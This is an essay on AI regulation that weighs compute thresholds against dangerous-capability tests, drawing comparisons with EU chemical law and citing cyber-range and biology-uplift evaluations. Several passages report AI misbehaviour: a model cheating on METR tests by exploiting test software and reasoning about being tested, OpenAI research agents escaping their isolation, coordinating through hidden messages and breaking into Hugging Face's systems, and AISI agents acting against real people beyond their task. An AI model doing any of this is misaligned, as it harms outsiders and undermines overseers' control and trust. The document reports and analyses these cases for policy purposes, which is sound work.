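A dangerous-capability test checks directly for the ability that a compute threshold is meant to predict. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that capabilities are therefore a better proxy for risk than training compute. They would use compute only as a first filter, and capabilities to decide whether a model needs more safeguards.

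Testers with access to a model can assess it without knowing how its developer trained it. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Testers could examine a small biological model in a similar way, but a law that requires tests only above a compute threshold would not oblige anyone to do so.

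### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

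When a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, what testers conclude depends heavily on how many attempts they make. It fails a single attempt 70% of the time, three in a row 34% of the time (0.7³), and ten in a row only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A tester who made one attempt would probably have reported that Mythos Preview could not complete the attack.

A test of ten attempts can still miss a rarer ability. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all ten in 60% of such tests. An attacker who could make many more attempts would probably succeed eventually, although on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders.

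In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase could be luck. Two identical models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment, gives better evidence that the newer version was more capable:

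| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

AISI had warned in April that the model's failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

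The two versions had the same name and presumably took similar amounts of training compute, so a FLOP count would hardly have distinguished them. AISI's tests did so only because AISI tested the second version too. A developer that tested only the first version would have underestimated its model's capabilities.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range took five months to prepare, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

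The new range may therefore not help much to rank the next generation of models. That matters less if the test only has to trigger a duty, because even if every new model solves the range, the result can still show that each one has passed the threshold. It can't show whether a model has also passed a higher threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

A test can also overstate a danger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a misconfigured router in Zero Energy that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

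AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget could improve the models' performance. That seems right for this network, but the models might not do as well against a company whose staff were watching.

### Biology at a computer and in a laboratory

The worry about biological weapons is often that a model will help a person, so researchers have to test people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

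Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, both groups worked in a laboratory on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

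Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This result is inconclusive because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

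Weaker evidence suggests a modest benefit. People with models reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at higher rates than people without them. They also succeeded more often at growing human cells (69% against 55%), though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that estimate is also compatible with no benefit.

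So models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with computer-based tasks but not much, if at all, in the laboratory. This may be partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Whether a capability threshold applies to such models could therefore depend on which of the two tests the regulator chose.

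Anthropic had already run its own trials in which novices tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the models helped them noticeably. According to Zhang and colleagues, this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model, but it made no clear difference to how many finished.

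This shows how much a precautionary classification can rest on judgement, as did OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks. It doesn't show that Anthropic raised a false alarm. The laboratory trial covered only novices, and a model might help trained biologists more, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

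Companies can't easily wait for better evidence, because laboratory trials are slow. According to an essay by one of the trial's senior authors for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

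The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are reliable. It also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Releasing a model between trials is reasonable only if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. Adding safeguards too early also has a drawback, because a filter for dangerous biology will sometimes block a legitimate scientific question.

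### Why a failed test is weak evidence

When a model completes a harmful task in a test, it can do that task under those conditions, but when a model fails, the testers know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it.

AISI's cyber tests show that a model's results can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. On the shorter tasks, AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across several years. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt under that limit, and it also completed the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. On the cyber ranges, where AISI allowed 100 million tokens, the best models were still making progress when they reached the limit.

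The result also depends on how people use the model. In the computer-based study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one. Better instruction might have helped, though people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

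Tools can give a model abilities it lacks by itself. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes general-purpose AI agents that can increasingly run specialised biological design models for a user. Testers who examined the general model alone would miss what the two can do together. If they examined only the specialised model, they might assume that few people have the skill to use it.

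A later developer can add abilities through further training, as the newer version of Mythos Preview shows. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model with one set of tools and becomes less informative as either changes.

A provider can use benchmark results to argue against the EU's presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Low scores are poor evidence unless the provider also shows how hard its testers tried to raise them, and it has little reason to try hard. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Capability thresholds seem to create the same incentive. Low scores from an outside tester with a large budget and no stake in the result would be more convincing.

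### Cheating and test recognition

Even a high score can be hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, for example, it exploited faults in the test software to find the hidden answers.

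The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

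An attempt in which the model copies a hidden answer could reasonably count as a failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can write the program. But finding and exploiting a fault in the test software is a real skill, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks should know about it, so there is also a case for counting the attempt as a success. Leaving these attempts out avoids the choice but removes most of the evidence on the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

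METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely on less direct evidence when its own test failed. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published summary. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

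METR also observed that the model showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it than in ordinary use, which would make the result a poor guide to what users will encounter. METR's observation does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on purpose.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, since OpenAI was evidently able to detect it. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because developers might be unable to tell whether it had stopped misbehaving or had learned to avoid detection.

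### Unexpected harms, including harm from the tests

Testers can look only for harms that someone has thought of. The laboratory trial examined one route to one kind of harm, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with experts. In the next case, a harm that the testers had not set out to measure occurred during the test.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hard cybersecurity tasks, with weaker safeguards than in its public products so that it could find out what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, partly to find answers to the test.

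OpenAI set up the tasks to measure whether an agent could exploit software, not whether separate agents would work together. But the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, shared what they had discovered and divided the work. OpenAI says this made them far more capable than any one of them would have been alone. A score for each agent would not have captured that gain.

Some of the agents already had the answers they needed but continued the attack. They had read about the test online and inferred that the scoring software would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra attacks did not raise the agents' scores.

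The difficulty of the test was part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked on a task. Testers need very hard tasks to measure the most capable models, as AISI found when its ranges became too easy, but such tasks may give the agents more reason to break the rules.

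Independent evidence on the incident is limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, agents left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and its security staff did not detect the July activity until the 19th.

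The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that required tests and safeguards only before release would not have covered it. Testing also carries a risk that counting compute does not, because testers have to run a model before they know which safeguards it needs, and they often run it with its usual safeguards switched off.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that agents in one of AISI's own cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

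AISI had given those agents internet access because real attackers have it. The new limits should make the tests safer, but they may make it harder to find out what a model could do for an attacker without them.

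## How far the comparison between chemicals and AI holds

Several writers have looked to chemical law for ideas about regulating AI, but nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of tonnage bands with compute thresholds.

### Earlier comparisons

In the blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Leigh Dodds (2020) imagined a version of REACH for uses of AI such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, test them with agreed methods, and share data and costs. REACH can make companies share costs because many sell the same substance. AI developers rarely sell the same model, so they would have less to share. Dodds accepts that the scheme suits only uses with similar data needs.

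*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH as one precedent for a national register of advanced models, alongside American registers of drugs and nuclear materials. Businesses that use an advanced model would have to check that its developer had registered it, much as REACH bans the sale of unregistered substances. But the register would mostly collect information that developers already have, whereas REACH can require new studies. It would also start above the most capable models of 2024, while REACH starts at one tonne. The campaign group ClientEarth complains in *No data, no market* (2023) that even REACH's data requirements leave out too many substances, and a register that starts above every existing model would leave out a far larger share.

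Pistillo (2026) reads REACH most closely, in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, but it doesn't define scientific research. Product-oriented research is exempt only until the model goes into use. Pistillo suggests borrowing REACH's distinction between the two, which depends on the work's purpose and scale. Under that distinction, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault would probably be exempt, but a model that a company uses internally to improve its next product would not be.

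A compute figure could replace REACH's limit of one tonne a year for scientific research, but its requirement of "controlled conditions" is harder to apply to AI because a model, unlike a chemical, can search for a way out of containment. OpenAI's research model found a way out of its test environment.

That model was never meant for release, and American chemical law offers a precedent for covering such cases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) points out that the EPA also oversees new chemicals during research and test marketing. Manufacturers must assess the health risks beforehand, and for some activities they must show that the risk is not unreasonable.

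### What tonnage and compute stand for

REACH's two triggers cover both parts of risk. Tonnage indicates exposure, and toxicity tests identify hazard. Compute thresholds and dangerous-capability tests both concern hazard. Each can be used to correct errors in the other, but neither measures exposure, which depends on how many people use the model and what it is connected to.

REACH is a limited guide for AI regulators because a model's compute does not directly indicate exposure. A low-tonnage substance may be highly toxic but reach few people, which is some reason to require less data on it. Low compute is a reason to expect weaker capabilities, but the model may still reach hundreds of millions of people.

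Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute is also an indirect sign of exposure, because people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. They still call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because it is linked to risk only through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. If each of these three correlations were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute and risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

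Compute resembles tonnage more closely as a sign of what a company can afford. Heim and Koessler put the cost of computing at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶. At those 2024 prices, the $1.9 million laboratory trial of novices would add:

- 2.7% to the computing cost of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP;
- 27% at 10²⁵ FLOP;
- 270% at 10²⁴ FLOP.

This supports requiring more expensive tests at higher compute, for the same reason that REACH requires more expensive studies at higher tonnages. Some American proposals would have done something similar. One 2024 bill would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo and colleagues. Affordability is a reason to spare small developers some costs, but it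 doesn't show that their models are safe.

### What could play the part of tonnage in AI

The most obvious candidate is the number of users, which the EU already counts for online platforms. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes a related measure, the frequency of deployment, as one of two dimensions for deciding who is liable for harm.

The total computing used to run a model is closer to yearly tonnage, because it measures the amount supplied. Suppose 100 million people each receive 5,000 tokens a day from a model with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 10²³ FLOP a day. If training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, running the model would exceed that total after 60 days. A provider that runs the model on its own servers could report the computing used as easily as a factory reports its output.

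Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that regulators can know user numbers only after release, which may be too late. This objection is decisive for tests that must happen before release. It matters less for duties such as monitoring and incident reporting, which can grow with use just as REACH's data requirements grow with tonnage.

The number of users is also a poor measure of the risk of deliberate misuse. If one user in a million wants to build a weapon, a model with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of having at least one such user. With 3 million users the chance is about 95%. Growing to 300 million users would add only about 5 percentage points, although it would also increase the number of attempts. Cases of ordinary harm, such as bad medical advice, should however rise roughly in line with use.

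With **open release**, anyone can download the model, and the developer loses its figures on use. It can count downloads from its own site, but it can't track the copies people make or how they use them. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that controlling information differs from controlling physical material. Unlike a barrel of solvent, a model doesn't run out, and it can be copied a thousand times at almost no cost. For an open model, the developer's yearly figures would be as misleading as yearly tonnage is for PFAS.

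These measures don't cover internal use. A research model with no public users can still harm outsiders if it has internet access. Exposure for such models depends on what they can reach.

### Where the two fields differ in practice

A tonne of benzene is as toxic today as it was in 2006, so REACH's tonnage limits need little updating. But the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which is one of the lower estimates. If chemicals became more dangerous per tonne at that rate, a 10-tonne limit would have to fall to 625 kilograms within three years to cover the same level of danger. An AI law with a fixed compute threshold therefore needs a procedure for changing it and someone to carry that procedure out.

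Toxicologists can test a substance once and use the result for decades, but a test of an AI model may soon be out of date because developers can change the model every few weeks. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the compute, and they favor retesting periodically instead of after every small change. A model that needs only a little extra training to become dangerous is like a precursor, a chemical used to make a more dangerous one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists precursors along with the weapons themselves. Capability tests could similarly cover models like this by including a modest attempt to retrain them for harm.

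*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and REACH covers 40 to 120 times that many substances. A regulator could therefore examine each of those models far more thoroughly than ECHA can examine a dossier. This advantage disappears at lower compute thresholds, especially if every modified version counts as a new model.

**Standard tests.** Laboratories follow agreed guidelines for toxicity studies, so ECHA can compare results from different companies. AI testers have no equivalent set of methods, and their hardest tests can become too easy within months. Developers can also train a model on the questions in a published test, whereas publishing a toxicity test doesn't change how a chemical performs on it. AI regulators would therefore need to standardise the procedure while keeping some of the tasks secret.

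Splitting an activity to stay under a threshold is easier with chemicals than with AI. Many small sales of a chemical add up to the same total exposure as one large sale, but a developer that divides its compute between ten separate models gets ten weaker models. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists splitting a single training run among several companies as a way around a threshold, along with distillation and fine-tuning. The paper finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Chemical companies also report their own tonnage, but an inspector can compare it with invoices and customs records.

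Under REACH, anyone in a chemical supply chain who learns of a new hazard has to tell their supplier. The AI Act has a gap here, according to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025). It doesn't require providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk category to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. So if a small model turns out to be dangerous, its developer may find out late. The duty to report new hazards is one of the easier parts of REACH to copy, because it needs no threshold.

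### Compute as a first filter

The most common position is that compute should be used to select which models get attention, and tests to determine which safeguards they need. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also considers compute most useful as an initial measure. Heim and Koessler give the general principle that a crude proxy should trigger only light and provisional duties, while a better one can justify expensive and lasting ones. For example, a developer might have to secure a large model against theft as a precaution, but could relax that security if tests showed little danger.

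Transformer also argues that without a filter, every developer would have to run dangerous-capability tests on every new model, which start-ups couldn't afford. The article assumes that new dangers will appear first in the models with the most compute. If testers found none at one level, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation of models.

Chemical law supports basing stricter duties on better triggers, since REACH uses tonnage mostly to require information and bases most of its controls on hazard.

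The chemical record gives less support for raising the threshold after each clean test result. Raising it would make sense if danger stayed confined to the models trained with the most compute, but older capabilities take less and less compute to reach, and Transformer explicitly leaves their later spread aside. Under REACH, quantity determines who has to look for a hazard, so nobody has to test a solvent registered at 6 tonnes a year for harm to the unborn. In the German audits, even companies above the threshold often failed to supply adequate data.

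### Capability or risk first

Koessler and colleagues would start from the harm that society is willing to accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A regulator could set a similar limit for AI and then work out what capability would breach it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly risk that at least one succeeds is then about 0.05%. If the regulator accepts an increase of at most 0.05 percentage points, a model may at most double each group's chance of success, and that doubling becomes the capability threshold.

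The calculation lets others challenge the choice of threshold, which is its main advantage over a company's private judgement. It also shows why Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not settle them. Nobody knows the number of groups or their chances, and even the large laboratory trial of novices probably would not have detected a doubling of the odds.

Hazard-based duties in chemical law protect people at any tonnage once authorities know the hazard, which is one reason to apply capability thresholds to AI models whatever their compute. But if a regulator had to prove a model was dangerous before demanding tests, a capability threshold would fail as the EU's rules before REACH did. It works better if developers have to test by default, though the law then still needs a way to decide which developers must test.

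### Scepticism about compute thresholds

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by the AI company Cohere, argues that compute doesn't determine capability and capability doesn't determine risk. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research arm. Better data, new designs and training after the main run can improve a model with little extra compute. How dangerous the model is depends on where people use it and what safeguards it has. Cohere says thresholds work well for things like low birth weight because the link between the number and the harm is clear and direct.

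Cohere supports the claim about capability with examples of small models that beat bigger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it compares the models' size rather than their training compute. Training the smaller model on 22.5 times as much text as the larger one would take the same amount of compute. The complaint that current thresholds would probably cover no existing model is also out of date, since dozens of models now exceed the EU's threshold.

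Meyers and colleagues likewise want the EU to reconsider its thresholds, because distillation and specialised small models may soon make compute a poor guide to risk. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave their project support or input.)

PFAS are good evidence for the sceptics, because the tonnage trigger missed most of them. The sceptics' warning about gaming also applies more strongly to AI than to chemicals. A company that cuts production to avoid a tonnage band at least puts less of the substance on the market. If a developer stays below a compute threshold by using more efficient methods, its model may be just as capable. Heim and Koessler reply that less compute means a weaker model, but this holds only while methods stay the same.

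The EU's experience with chemicals gives little support for abolishing compute thresholds, though. Regulators kept tonnage despite its faults because they had no better measure available before testing. Cohere itself suggests adding other measures or adjusting the threshold over time, which is compatible with using compute as a first filter.

### Triggers based on the developer

A law can also attach duties to a company instead of to each model, as California's SB 53 does in part. Pistillo notes that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models as well as from public release. A company's security and testing staff serve all of its models, so it makes sense to regulate those models together. A company-wide duty also leaves less room to argue about whether a modified model is a new one.

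Seveso III works similarly. Once a site is covered, the operator has to manage accident risks across the whole site. Small stocks of several toxic substances can together bring a site over the threshold, and a developer trigger could likewise add up the compute of all a company's models.

But a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and SB 53 also has a compute condition, so it shares the problems of compute thresholds. A trigger based on the developer seems best suited to duties that only an organisation can carry out, such as securing its computers and protecting whistleblowers.

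### Four hypothetical models under a combined rule

Suppose a law combines these ideas:

- **Compute:** above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer must notify the regulator and run full capability tests.
- **Screening:** before release, every developer answers short questions about a model's training data and purpose and runs a few quick tests. A warning sign leads to a full test for that danger.
- **Capability:** a model that reaches a capability threshold needs safeguards, whatever its compute, and during internal use as well.
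- **Use:** above 10 million monthly users, the developer must monitor the model for harm and report incidents.

The four models are:

| Model | Training compute | Monthly users | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and safe | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 200,000 | None that tests can find |
| Large and dangerous | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 80 million | Can break into company networks |
| Small and dangerous | 10²² FLOP | 300 | Can design highly toxic molecules |
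| Small and widely used | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 60 million | Sometimes gives harmful medical advice |

Their duties under three different laws would be:

| Model | Compute alone | Tests only above the compute threshold | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and safe | All duties | Tests | Notification, screening and tests |
| Large and dangerous | All duties | Tests and safeguards | The same as for the large, safe model, plus safeguards and incident reports |
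| Small and dangerous | None | None | Screening, a full test and safeguards |
| Small and widely used | None | None | Screening, monitoring and incident reports |

The compute threshold flags the large model even though it is safe, but testing it adds fairly little to its cost. At the 2024 price, its developer spent about $28 million on computing, so even a $1.9 million trial would add only 7%. After the trial, the developer can leave out safeguards that would block legitimate questions.

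All three laws cover the large, dangerous model if its testers try hard enough to find its dangerous capabilities. The combined rule also requires the safeguards before release, while the company is using the model internally.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the small, dangerous model. Researchers switched MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, from searching for the least toxic molecules to searching for the most toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Designing a molecule is only one step towards making a weapon, but no general compute threshold would have led anyone to examine the tool.

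Screening could catch such a model, because training data on toxicity are an obvious warning sign. Unlike in the similar screen in REACH's lowest band, the warning sign here determines which test the developer must run. The screen still depends on honest answers and on somebody having thought of the danger.

The small, widely used model shows why exposure needs its own trigger. If each user asks one health question a month and one answer in 100,000 is harmful, 600 people a month receive harmful advice. A test of 1,000 questions would have only a 1% chance of finding such an answer. Monitoring could find the problem soon after release, because so many people use the model.

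A lower compute threshold would be a poor substitute for the screening and use triggers. It would have to fall to 10²² FLOP to cover both small models. Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 models above 10²³ FLOP when they wrote, and a threshold of 10²² FLOP would require full tests of all of those and many more.
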